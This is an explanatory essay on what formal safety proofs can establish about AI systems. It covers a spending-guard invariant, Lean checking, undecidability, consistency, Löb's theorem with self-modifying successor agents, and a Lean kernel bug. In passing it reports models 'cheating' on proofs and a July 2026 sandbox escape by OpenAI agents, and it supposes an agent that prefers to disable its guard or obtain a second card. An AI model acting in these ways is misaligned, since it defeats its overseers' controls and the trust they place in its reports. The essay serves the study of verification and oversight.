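# What Formal Safety Proofs Establish About AI Systems, and How Far Their Axioms Can Be Trusted

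## What a formal safety guarantee is made of

A formal safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system, assuming it works as described, never does what a written requirement forbids. Engineers have built such proofs for compilers, operating-system kernels and cryptographic code. The idea is more ambitious in AI safety. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argued that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems should have to supply quantitative guarantees, because testers can always miss a serious failure. A proof can cover every input to a mathematical description of the system, but the real system's safety depends on how well that description matches the machine, its surroundings and its owner's wishes.

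### A guard on an agent's spending

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out. Suppose an agent has access to an account, and its owner wants it to spend at most 100 units. A short, ordinary program called the guard sits between the agent and the account and keeps a running total, *spent*, of the agent's payments. When the agent requests a payment *p* (a whole number, zero or more), the guard checks whether *spent* + *p* is at most 100. If it is, the guard makes the payment and adds *p* to the total. Otherwise, it blocks the payment and leaves the total unchanged. For example, if the agent has already spent 70 units, the guard blocks a request for 40 but allows one for 30.

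Write s₀ for the total at the start, sₙ for the total after n requests, and p for the next request. The guard then comes down to three lines:

- s₀ = 0
- sₙ₊₁ = sₙ + p, if sₙ + p ≤ 100
- sₙ₊₁ = sₙ, otherwise

The proof that sₙ ≤ 100 for every n is by induction. The total starts at 0, which is below 100. Suppose the total is at most 100 after n requests. If the guard allows the next request, the new total is sₙ + p, which the guard has just checked is at most 100. If the guard blocks it, the total stays at sₙ, which was already at most 100. The total therefore never exceeds 100, however long the agent runs. Computer scientists call a property that holds at the start and is preserved by every step an invariant.

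The argument doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its requests. The recorded total stays at or below 100 even if the agent is stupid, hostile or far cleverer than the person who wrote the guard. This is much of the appeal of formal proof for AI safety.

Finding the right invariant can be harder than the example suggests. Suppose the guard also stores the remaining budget and allows a payment whenever p is at most that number. "Spent is at most 100" is still true of every run, but induction on that property alone fails. A state with 90 spent and 50 remaining satisfies the property, and a payment of 50 from there brings spent to 140. No run ever reaches that state, but the induction step must cover every state that satisfies the property. The proof needs a stronger invariant, that spent plus remaining equals exactly 100 and remaining is never negative. Each payment moves p from remaining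 to spent, so the sum does not change, and the limit on spending follows. For large programs, finding such strengthened invariants is a good part of the work.

### From an argument to a formal proof

The reasoning so far is a proof for human readers. A formal proof is a finite chain of steps from axioms and definitions to a conclusion, in which fixed rules permit every step, so that a program can check it without understanding it. In Lean, a programming language that doubles as a tool for stating and checking proofs, the central step looks like this:

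```
def step (spent p : Nat) : Nat :=
  if spent + p ≤ 100 then spent + p else spent

theorem step_safe (spent p : Nat) (h : spent ≤ 100) :
    step spent p ≤ 100 := by
  unfold step
  split <;> assumption
```

The definition of `step` is the system model, the mathematical description of the program that the proof is about. The theorem statement, up to the word `by`, is part of the specification, the formal statement of what the system must always or never do. The full specification covers whole runs, and proving it takes one more short induction. The last two lines are instructions for building the proof by separating the two cases and proving each from a fact already available.

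The proof checker is the program that accepts or rejects the result. Its small trusted core, the kernel, applies the logical rules, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains for Lean. A checker is sound if it accepts only valid proofs. A sound checker applies the same test to a proof written by a professor as to one written by a language model.

So far, the guarantee covers only a number in the guard's memory, but the owner cares about money. To cover the money, the guarantee needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. For the guard, two statements are enough: money leaves the account only through the guard, and a recorded payment of p removes exactly p units. Given these, the bound on the record is also a bound on the money. Without a world model, as Dalrymple and colleagues point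 out, one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, not what the outputs lead to.

### Five things that have to hold

The guarantee on the agent's spending therefore relies on five things, and each can fail while the other four hold.

| The guarantee relies on | In the spending example | What a failure would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Logical axioms | Induction over the whole numbers, with the rest of Lean's type theory | The theory proves false statements, so a proof in it is no evidence of safety |
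| Proof checker | Lean's kernel and the computer that runs it | The kernel accepts a chain with an illegal step |
| Specification | Recorded spending never exceeds 100 | The owner also wanted to rule out certain purchases at any price |
| System model | The three-line rule for the total | Two simultaneous requests for 30 both find a total of 70, and both go through |
| World model | Money leaves only through the guard, in the recorded amount | The agent gets hold of a second payment card |

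Here, an assumption of the guarantee means anything that must hold for the proved statement to make the deployed system safe, whether or not it appears in the proof. The second card is the kind of assumption that proofs usually leave out. The trusted base is narrower and includes only the software and hardware whose correctness the guarantee relies on without proof, such as the kernel, the processor the guard runs on and, unless someone has verified it, the compiler that turned the guard into machine code.

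### Three meanings of "axiom"

The remark that a proof is only as good as its axioms can mean three different things, and people often respond to a meaning other than the one intended.

Logical axioms are the basic principles of the theory in which a proof is written, such as set theory or Lean's type theory. They are the same for a proof about prime numbers and a proof about a payment guard. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard was referring to logical axioms when he said that a recent computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem used "no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics" (TechRadar, *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*).

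Mathematicians also use the word "axiom" for parts of a definition, such as the axioms of a group, which fix what counts as a group. "The total starts at 0" is of this type. A definition cannot be false, but it can fail to describe what people had in mind. Someone who complains that a safety proof has the wrong axioms may mean that its definition of harm leaves out much of what we would call harm.

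Unlike a theorem about Fermat's equation, every guarantee about a deployed system also depends on assumptions about the world. For example, "money leaves only through the guard" is a factual claim that can be true one day and false the next if the bank issues another card.

Lean makes the confusion easier because its keyword `axiom` accepts any statement, so a user can declare the claim about the account with the same word that introduces a principle of logic. Lean can also list the declared axioms a theorem depends on, and careful projects publish the list. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting the long-term memory of AI agents, includes such a list and confirms the absence of `sorryAx`, the marker Lean leaves where someone has skipped a proof. These lists are useful, but they include only declared axioms, not assumptions that are built into definitions or were never written down.

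### Four kinds of guarantee

Proofs about code are the most developed kind, and the spending guard is a small example. The system model in these proofs is a program, as source code or machine instructions, and the specification restricts what the program may do.

A certificate for a neural network is a proof about one trained network over a region of inputs. The simplest method computes a range for each unit's output from the ranges of its inputs. If a unit outputs 2x − y, or 0 when that is negative, and x ranges over 0.4 to 0.6 and y over 0.1 to 0.3, then the output lies between 0.5 and 1.1 for every input in that region. Repeating this layer by layer can prove, for instance, that no change smaller than a certain size alters the network's label for a photograph. But the ranges can be too wide, because the method ignores how quantities depend on one another. For x between 0 and 1, it gives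 x − x a range of −1 to 1, though the answer is always 0. These overestimates accumulate from layer to layer. Exact methods avoid them by treating the "zero" and "positive" cases of each unit separately, which in the worst case doubles the computation with every unit.

Theorems about idealised agents concern a mathematically defined decision-maker rather than an actual program, and establish what it would do. Suppose an agent always takes the option with the highest expected value, and suppose that disabling the spending guard carries no penalty and only adds options. Then the agent can do at least as well with the guard off, because the maximum over a larger set is never smaller. Safety researchers in this tradition look for conditions that would reverse the conclusion, so that the agent prefers to leave the guard alone. The theorems apply to a real system only to the extent that it resembles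 the idealised agent.

The remaining kind is a proved bound on probability. Dalrymple and colleagues count a sound upper limit on the chance of violating the specification as a guarantee, alongside outright proof. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of the guard failing to record a given payment is at most 1 in 10,000. The probability that at least one of several events occurs cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of at least one such failure over 1,000 payments is at most 1,000 × 1/10,000, or 0.1. This proves the bound of 0.1 given the 1 in 10,000 figure, which has to come from outside the proof.

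### Why the question matters in late 2026

Formal proofs used to be rare because people had to write them by hand. Georges Gonthier's 2005 formalisation of the four-colour theorem, which *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) calls a landmark, ran to about 60,000 lines of Rocq, a proof assistant comparable to Lean. The Fermat proof that Buzzard praised has 13 million lines of Lean, and TechRadar reports that an internal research model at the AI company Anthropic produced it in 11 days, largely unsupervised. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* reports that another company, Axiom Math, turned the 7,654 pages of the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry, into about 16 million lines. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in roughly 17 million lines of Lean, too many for any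 human to read. Hindustan Times reports that the non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through the checker the next day and declared "full confidence" in it.

*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) found that AI-generated proofs are wordier than human ones, so line counts somewhat overstate what AI has achieved, and comparing 13 million lines with 60,000 does not measure difficulty. The paper's cost figures are more informative. Verified Rust code cost a few dollars per line, with wide variation between algorithms and models. At that price, a 10,000-line library would cost tens of thousands of dollars. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes parallel coding agents porting a verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks.

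The largest formal verification effort on ordinary software so far is Anthropic's. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and the verification firm Theorem report that the model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to try to crash it. It turned these tests into specifications and then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes makes the program fail. The proofs come to about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), and the work exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One of them, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of around 64 megabytes and over 2 gigabytes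 of memory, according to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*.

This result can be analysed in the same way as the spending guard. The specification came from tests that programmers had already written, so Anthropic did not have to invent one, but the proofs are limited to what those tests exercise. The system model describes the instructions of one type of processor, RISC-V, and a Linux environment, and РБК-Украина notes that it covers only single-threaded programs. The proofs hardly need a world model, because "does not crash" is a property of the program alone. This helped make the project feasible, but it is also a reason for caution in treating the project as a step towards proving that an AI system does no harm.

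Other companies are doing similar work. Google DeepMind announced in November that its agents had verified the code behind the messaging app Signal's encryption, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). Axiom Math raised $200 million in March at a valuation of $1.6 billion, partly on the promise of applying its mathematical methods to code, according to The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it*. Inc. Russia reports funding of $295 million for Harmonic and $70 million for &Truth, two competitors. Clark Barrett, who co-founded &Truth, is one of Dalrymple's co-authors.

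In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) is optimistic because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again, so it does not matter if a language model writes nonsense. This argument is correct and explains why proof writing suits language models better than most tasks do, but it covers at most one of the five dependencies. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* reports that models still try to "cheat", even though Lean detects most of their errors. Cade Metz, writing for The New York Times, points to the step before any proof, where someone has to formally specify how the application should behave.

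### What nobody can yet prove about frontier models

None of these projects has proved that a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable systems of the day, will not deceive its users or help with a crime. The obstacle is that no one has a property like "spent is at most 100" for such a model, one that the computation preserves from one step to the next and that implies the behaviour people want. Developers do have an exact system model of the network's arithmetic, because they have all its weights.

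Writing the specification is just as hard. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it, so a formal version would need a very detailed world model. The specification could instead require that the system never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network, which is difficult for a black-box model.

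At present, researchers can prove claims only about a large model's surroundings or its identity. *PerMIT* proves claims about the surroundings. Like the theorem about the guard, its theorems hold for any agent strategy and start either from an empty store or from any state that satisfies an invariant. One theorem shows that, under stated conditions, the agent's replies and recorded operations are the same across runs with independently chosen attacks on its memory. The Lean proofs cover the single-user design. They do not cover any of the probability bounds or the version in which many users share memory.

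FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and academic and industrial partners, produces a cryptographic proof that a specific model generated a specific reply, so that a customer or an outside evaluator can detect a provider who quietly substitutes a cheaper model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a test on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) takes about 17 seconds, but producing it takes roughly 72 times as much computation per graphics processor as running the model normally. The proof shows which model wrote the reply, but the customer still has to judge whether the reply is true or safe to act on. Anthropic acknowledges a gap even in the proof of which model was used, because the system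 exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and running code, and the team does not promise that the three agree.

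## What a proof adds to testing, and the logical axioms behind it

### Why passed tests never add up to "never"

"Recorded spending never exceeds 100" is a claim about every sequence of payment requests an agent could make. A single sequence that pushes recorded spending above 100 refutes it, and anyone can confirm this by running the guard on that sequence. Testing other sequences without exceeding the limit doesn't establish the claim, however many are tested, because the next one might exceed it.

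Logicians have names for the two sides of this asymmetry. A statement is Σ1 ("sigma-one") if it means that at least one case passes a check that a computer can always finish, and Π1 ("pi-one") if it means that every case passes such a check. One such check is whether program P, run on input x for s steps, commits a violation. "P has an exploit" is Σ1 because it means that some x and s produce a violation, and "P is safe" is Π1 because it means that none do. The preprint *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) uses this distinction to compare hacking with theorem proving. A hacker who finds an exploit and a mathematician who finds a proof have each found a single object that establishes a Σ1 statement. A defender wants to establish a Π1 statement, which no single case can do.

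Suppose a programmer forgets to remove a debugging line from the guard's code, and the line lets through any payment of exactly 7,919 units. A tester who tries a million random payments of up to a billion units has about one chance in a thousand of triggering it. An agent that can read the code may find it at once.

The million passed tests are still evidence that random payments rarely slip through. Kang and Kim's claim that a tested system is assured of nothing about its next input follows from their definition of assurance, under which a statement is either derived or not assured at all. If confidence comes in degrees, tests raise it by an amount that depends on how closely future inputs resemble the tested ones, and an adversary will try to find inputs that don't resemble them.

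A real computer has finite memory, so a tester could in principle check every state it can reach, and a complete check would be a proof. But 300 bits of memory, enough for fewer than 40 characters of text, already have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. For most software, checking every state is as impractical as if there were infinitely many.

### How a finite argument covers every case

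An invariant avoids this. Each part of the guard's proof concerns a single state or step, so the verifier can establish it from the code without going through the cases or following any run.

For a run of three requests, we can apply the single-step argument three times. A run of a million requests would require applying it a million times. The principle of induction replaces all this repetition with one inference: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every whole number has it. This principle is a logical axiom, and the guard's proof relies on it to get from a few checks to infinitely many runs.

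Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, allows induction on every property its language can express. The proof about the guard needs much less, because a computer can check "the total after n requests is at most 100" for each n, and a weaker theory, primitive recursive arithmetic, already allows induction on such properties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, logicians often treat this weaker theory as unproblematic and use it to study more controversial ones. A proof written in Lean can draw on a far stronger theory but may not use all of it.

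### What undecidability rules out

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. Then someone could write a program D that runs H on D's own code, loops forever if H answers "stops", and stops if H answers "loops". H would therefore be wrong about D.

The result carries over to safety. Given any program M, we can build a new program that runs M and then, if M stops, pays out 101 units. The new program breaks the spending limit if and only if M stops. A method that correctly sorted all programs into safe and unsafe would therefore determine which programs stop, which no method can do. Kang and Kim give a general form of this argument, for any violation that a harmless earlier computation neither causes nor prevents.

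The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but not a proof about a particular program. It therefore leaves open whether a given AI system can be proved safe, and the guard's proof is unaffected. A verifier may also leave some cases undecided. A compiler that rejects every program it can't show to be safe will reject some safe ones, but it need not accept any unsafe ones. Kang and Kim conclude that engineers should build a system that contains an agent so that its safety is proved before deployment, instead of building it first and looking for a proof later.

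A cleverer search does not remove the limit either. Suppose an AI model proposes possible exploits, a harness tries each one, and a rule determines when to give up and report "no exploit found". Kang and Kim prove that this report is wrong for infinitely many unsafe programs, however good the model is. If it were wrong for only finitely many, adding a table of those programs would give a search that correctly classifies every program as safe or unsafe, which is impossible. A better model is still worth using because it finds more exploits for the same budget.

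Some safe programs also have no proof of safety in a given theory, assuming the theory never proves an unsafe program safe. If every safe program had a proof, a computer could search for an exploit and a proof at the same time. One search would always succeed, so the computer could sort all programs into safe and unsafe, which no computer can do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the essence of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is the same fact, that a computer can list the members of some sets without being able to decide what belongs to them.

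### Why consistency is enough for a safety claim

Suppose that a theory T proves that a program is safe. Whether the program really is safe depends on whether T can prove falsehoods. One might expect to need the assurance that everything T proves is true, but for a Π1 claim it is enough that T never contradicts itself. The derivation is short:

1. Suppose T proves "P is safe", but P is not safe.
2. Then there is an input x₀ and a number of steps s₀ at which P commits a violation.
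3. This violation is a finite computation. T can reproduce it line by line, so T proves "P, run on x₀ for s₀ steps, commits a violation".
4. From this, T proves "P is not safe".
5. T now proves both a statement and its negation, so T is inconsistent.

So if T is consistent, every program it proves safe is safe according to the system model. In the spending example, if the theorem that the total never exceeds 100 were false, some sequence of requests, such as 60 and then 50, would bring the total to 110. Any theory that includes basic arithmetic would also prove that 0 + 60 + 50 is 110 and that 110 is more than 100, which contradicts the theorem.

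Most of the argument depends on step 3, which is a standard result. The university textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* proves that every computable relation is representable in any theory that includes Robinson arithmetic, a set of basic rules for addition and multiplication that leaves out induction. A relation is representable if, for any particular numbers, the theory proves that the relation holds when it does and proves that it fails when it doesn't. The result applies here because whether a program commits a violation within s₀ steps is computable.

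The derivation does not extend to claims that something will eventually happen. A consistent theory can prove a false statement of the form "there is a number such that ...", because there may be no finite computation that exposes the error. "After a stop command, the agent eventually halts" is a claim of this type, so relying on a proof of it requires more than consistency. "After a stop command, the agent halts within 1,000 steps" is again a Π1 claim, since a single run that is still going at step 1,001 refutes it. Safety requirements are therefore better written with deadlines, for logical reasons as well as practical ones.

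### Gödel's second theorem and the regress

"T is consistent" is itself a Π1 statement. It means that no chain of steps in T ends in a contradiction, so one such chain would refute it. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Lean's type theory contains more than enough arithmetic for the theorem to apply.

A theory's proof of its own consistency would not have reassured anyone, because, as *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out, an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. The real loss was David Hilbert's hope of proving the consistency of all mathematics from a small and unquestioned part of it. Gödel's theorem shows that this is impossible, because no part of mathematics can prove what the whole cannot. Set theory does prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent,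 but proving set theory consistent requires a stronger theory, whose own consistency requires a stronger one still, and so on without end.

Despite the regress, mathematicians may still have a conclusive argument for T's consistency from outside T, as the Stanford Encyclopedia stresses, because the theorem limits what T can prove about itself. In the 1930s, Gerhard Gentzen proved Peano arithmetic consistent using primitive recursive arithmetic plus one extra principle, induction along an ordering much longer than that of the whole numbers. *The Inconsistency of Arithmetic*, by the mathematician John Baez (2011), explains that this combination is neither stronger nor weaker than Peano arithmetic, so Gentzen did more than assume a larger theory to defend a smaller one. His proof is unlikely to persuade someone who already doubts induction, since it relies on a longer version of it.

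Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, accepts Gödel's theorem but disputes its usual reading. For each number n, Peano arithmetic can prove that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction. Artemov argues that a single finite proof within arithmetic shows how to produce all these proofs, and that this proves consistency in Hilbert's sense. He says the sentence Gödel showed to be unprovable is stronger, because in some unintended models "every number" also includes infinite objects that encode no real proof. He concludes that no logical barrier prevents AI systems from verifying themselves.

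One objection is that an inconsistent arithmetic would also contain Artemov's finite proof. He answers that our confidence should come from the informal argument, and that formalising it only certifies that it uses no principles from outside Peano arithmetic. If so, the argument can persuade someone who already accepts those principles, but it gives a doubter no new reason to accept them.

### How seriously to take the doubt

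A few eminent mathematicians have doubted that arithmetic is consistent. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) recalls that the Fields medallist Vladimir Voevodsky said in a 2010 lecture that he seriously suspected someone might one day find a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. About a year later, the Princeton mathematician Edward Nelson announced that he had found one, even in a small fragment of primitive recursive arithmetic. Such a contradiction would also have made the modest theory that the guard's proof needs inconsistent.

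Nelson had long distrusted induction. In a passage that Baez quotes, he observes that for each fixed level of complexity, arithmetic can prove that no proof up to that level ends in a contradiction, but it cannot prove this for all levels at once. This is close to the gap that Artemov describes, but Nelson drew the opposite lesson. He concluded that we have no right to assume that what holds for every numeral we could write down also holds for "every number" in the sense of the theory.

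Nelson's claimed contradiction depended on a theorem by Gregory Chaitin about the complexity of numbers, meaning the length of the shortest program that prints them. Chaitin showed that every consistent theory of the relevant type has a complexity ceiling and cannot prove that any particular number exceeds it. The ceiling depends on the length of a program that checks proofs in that theory. Nelson used many restricted versions of one theory, each with a cap on how complicated its proofs could be, and applied the full theory's ceiling to all of them. Terence Tao objected that a restricted theory can need a longer proof checker than the full one, because the checker has to store the cap. Nelson's argument used so many caps that the complexity of some had to exceed the ceiling.

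Tao first objected on 27 September 2011, the day Baez wrote about the claim. Nelson disagreed at first, and Tao explained the point twice more. On 1 October, in *inconsistency of P*, Nelson (2011) withdrew the claim and thanked Tao and Daniel Tausk, who had found the error independently. He added that the consistency of Peano arithmetic "remains an open problem".

Few mathematicians would agree with that last remark, and the episode should slightly raise our confidence in arithmetic. A capable mathematician tried hard to find a contradiction and failed, and experts located the mistake within days. Still, a failed attempt to find a contradiction is much like a passed test. Unless we use a proof that already relies on comparable principles, our confidence in a Π1 statement about arithmetic comes from the many cases in which nothing went wrong and from our sense that the axioms describe the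 whole numbers correctly.

On Kang and Kim's account, a safety proof gives us a better unproved statement to rely on. Without proofs, each new program brings a new safety claim supported only by its own tests. Proofs for different programs all rely on the same claim, that T is consistent, which logicians have studied for about a century. This seems right to me for Peano arithmetic, but Lean's type theory is much stronger and has had less scrutiny.

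In the forum thread *Edward Nelson claims proof of inconsistency in Peano Arithmetic*, one commenter put the probability of consistency at about 0.995 for Peano arithmetic and 0.99 for set theory. These are one person's guesses, and there is no record of how often past theories turned out to be inconsistent from which to calculate better ones. But nobody has ever found a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, whereas Lean's developers fixed several faults in its proof-checking kernel in 2026 alone.

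### Löb's theorem

An AI system that reasons by proof might adopt the rule "whatever I can prove is true". Martin Löb showed in 1955 why it cannot prove this rule within its own theory, T. If □A is the arithmetical sentence "T proves A", Löb's theorem says that whenever T proves □A → A ("if A is provable, then A"), T also proves A.

The proof uses three facts about provability, which hold for Peano arithmetic and stronger theories:

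- If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- T proves that if □(A → B) and □A, then □B.
- T proves □A → □□A.

It also needs a sentence S that is provably equivalent to "if S is provable, then A". Gödel's method for building self-referential sentences supplies one. Now suppose that T proves □A → A. Then T also proves each of the following:

1. S → (□S → A), from the way S was built.
2. □S → □(□S → A), from line 1 and the first two facts.
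3. □S → (□□S → □A), from line 2 and the second fact.
4. □S → □□S, the third fact.
5. □S → □A, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □S → A, from line 5 and the assumption □A → A.
7. S, because line 6 is exactly what S is equivalent to.
8. □S, from line 7 and the first fact.
9. A, from lines 6 and 8.

The argument works for any sentence A. If T proved the rule for every sentence, it would prove the rule for "0 = 1", and by line 9 it would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent theory can therefore prove "if A is provable, then A" only for sentences A that it already proves, where the rule is of no use. Gödel's second theorem is the special case in which A is "0 = 1", because "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" is another way to state that T is consistent.

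Löb's theorem prevents only a blanket endorsement of proofs that one has not seen. For any specific p, T does prove "if p is a proof of A, then A". If p is a proof of A, T proves A and so proves the conditional. If p is not a proof of A, T can prove that by computation, and the conditional follows because its first half is false.

### Approving a successor

An agent needs blanket endorsement to hand over its work. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove in T that the action is safe, and it wants to build a faster successor with the same policy. The agent can prove that the successor will act only when T proves the action safe. To conclude that the successor's actions will be safe, it must also infer "this action is safe" from "T proves that this action is safe", for actions that neither of them has considered yet. By Löb's theorem, it can make this inference only for actions it has already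 proved safe. It would therefore have to do all the successor's thinking in advance, which would leave little reason to build the successor.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). A "tiling" agent produces successors similar to itself, and LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls an agent's inability to form this kind of trust the "Löbian obstacle". The same difficulty arises when a machine rewrites its own code. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that the machine would want to know that everything it proves after the change will be true, but it cannot even establish this about its reasoning before the change.

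One partial answer is to give the parent a stronger theory. If the parent reasons in T plus the axiom "T is consistent", it can approve a successor that reasons in T, at least for Π1 claims of safety, by the derivation given earlier. But the successor lacks the extra axiom, so it can't approve a successor as strong as itself. A parent that starts with ten such axioms, each asserting the consistency of the theory below it, can start a line of ten generations, each with a weaker theory than the last. *Paradoxes of rational agency* reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to avoid this decline. Both give an infinite sequence of agents in which each agent can prove that it is justified in activating the next, and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power.

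Another option is to limit what the agent hands over. The agent could require its successor to submit each proof for checking, which Löb's theorem allows, or it could make part of the code, such as the spending guard, impossible to rewrite. The guard doesn't rely on the agent's reasoning, so it avoids the obstacle. The drawback is that something has to check every action for as long as the successor runs.

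A third route is to change the logic. Standard logics of knowledge contain the principle that whatever an agent knows is true, which has the same form as □A → A. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several of these logics, and standard logics of belief, become inconsistent once an agent can form self-referential sentences. It proposes two replacements that avoid the contradiction and still give a defensible account of human-like knowledge and belief.

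The best-developed answer replaces proof with probability. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a reasoner, called a logical inductor, that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it deduces more. Even if it currently thinks a statement unlikely, it assigns the statement a probability of at least 95% on the condition that it will later consider it more than 95% likely. Roughly speaking, it expects its later beliefs to change only for good reasons.

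The self-trust result avoids a paradox by giving the inductor access to its future beliefs only with limited precision. Take the sentence "my future self will give this sentence a probability below 0.5". If the future self gives it exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, so an inductor that learns this gives the sentence a very low probability, as it should. If it learns only that the future probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it gives the sentence roughly 0.5. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) adds that logical inductors trust the deductive process that feeds them in a weaker, finitary sense, so they do not escape Gödel's theorem either.

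The result is encouraging for successor approval but incomplete. It describes the long run and does not establish how soon the trust becomes reliable, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. It also concerns the accuracy of one reasoner's future beliefs, whereas a parent needs to know what a differently built successor will do. Some researchers still prefer this direction. A participant in the forum thread *seeking collaborators* reports losing interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results look strong enough and their solutions seem less suspicious.

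### Kang and Kim's four conditions

People who rely on Lean also move from "this is provable" to "this is true", but they do so from outside the theory, on the strength of a judgement that the theory is consistent. Kang and Kim list this judgement as one of four conditions that a proof of safety depends on and cannot itself establish:

- The proof checker is sound.
- The theory T is consistent.
- The mathematical definitions are adequate, so that the formal statement of safety means what people intended.
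- The "schema" is adequate. This is their term for the link between the symbols of the model and the deployed system, including which real channels count as inputs and which real events count as violations.

If one of these fails, the system may still be safe, but the proof no longer shows that it is. Kang and Kim say that the paper rests on known results and disclose that they used AI tools to help write and verify it. The steps that matter here, including the invariant, the consistency derivation and Gödel's theorem, agree with the established texts.

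The conditions match the five dependencies of the spending guard, except that the schema combines the system model with the world model. Separating the two is useful because a processor that departs from its description needs a different remedy from an agent that acquires a second payment card.

The soundness of the checker and the consistency of T are Π1 claims, so a single bad proof would expose a failure of either. No computation can settle whether a definition captures what people meant by safety, or whether a model fits the machine. Kang and Kim place the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents from their sandbox under the schema, since a valid proof about the model the testers had in mind would not have prevented it. They also write that every condition except the schema can be shared across proofs, which is true of the checker and the theory. But a specification such as "spend at most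 100 units" usually belongs to one system and one owner, and somebody has to get it right each time.

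## Whether the program that checks the proof can be trusted

### How a kernel checks a proof

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof of it as an expression of that type, much as 7 is an expression of the type "whole number". To check a proof, the kernel works out the expression's type from its parts and compares it with the statement.

The proof of the claim "if A and B, then B and A" is a function that takes a pair, consisting of a proof of A and a proof of B, and returns the same two proofs in the opposite order. The kernel starts from the input's assumed type, "A and B". The first part of the pair therefore proves A and the second part proves B, so the swapped pair proves "B and A". The kernel accepts the function because it turns any proof of "A and B" into a proof of "B and A", as the claim requires.

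Lean translates the instructions in the guard's proof, such as `split` and `assumption`, into an expression, and the kernel checks only that expression. The code that does the translation is much larger than the kernel. If it has a bug, the expression normally has the wrong type and the kernel rejects it. Most of Lean can therefore be faulty without letting a false theorem through, as long as the kernel is correct.

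This arrangement is a reason to keep the kernel small enough for people to read in full. The kernel of HOL Light, an older proof assistant, has about 500 lines. Lean's has thousands, partly because it also evaluates recursive functions and handles inductive types, which users define by listing the ways to build their members. The whole numbers are one example, since 0 is a whole number and so is n + 1 whenever n is. The kernel generates the principle of induction for each inductive type from its definition. The code that does this for more elaborate definitions is intricate, and several of the faults described below were in it.

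### What a proof of False means

In Lean, False is a statement that has no proof. If a kernel accepts a proof of it, every other statement becomes provable too. To see why, suppose we have proved both A and not-A. From A we can infer "A or B" for any B. Since not-A rules out the first alternative, B follows. We could therefore prove both that the guard never overspends and that it sometimes does.

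People who look for faults in a checker therefore try to prove False. A proof of False can only mean that something is broken, while a proof of a famous conjecture might be correct. The theory might be inconsistent, as Nelson believed of arithmetic, or the program might accept a step that the theory forbids. Every Lean fault in this section was in the software and needed only a repair, whereas an inconsistent theory would force mathematicians to change their axioms.

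A fault of this kind affects only proofs that relied on the faulty step, and it doesn't make earlier theorems false. Anyone can find the affected proofs by running the old proofs through the repaired checker.

### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and extensive testing has produced no exception.

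On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of a conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. It skipped no steps, and both Lean and nanoda, a separate checker by Chris Bailey, accepted it. Readers suspected a bug in the checking rather than a false conjecture, and on 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the argument to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later. Joachim Breitner reviewed it, and version 4.32.2 came out the same day. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described these events in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

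The kernel had skipped a check on part of certain elaborate inductive definitions. Ordinary source code could not exploit this, because the part of Lean that processes source code makes the same check. De Moura called the omission an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's theory.

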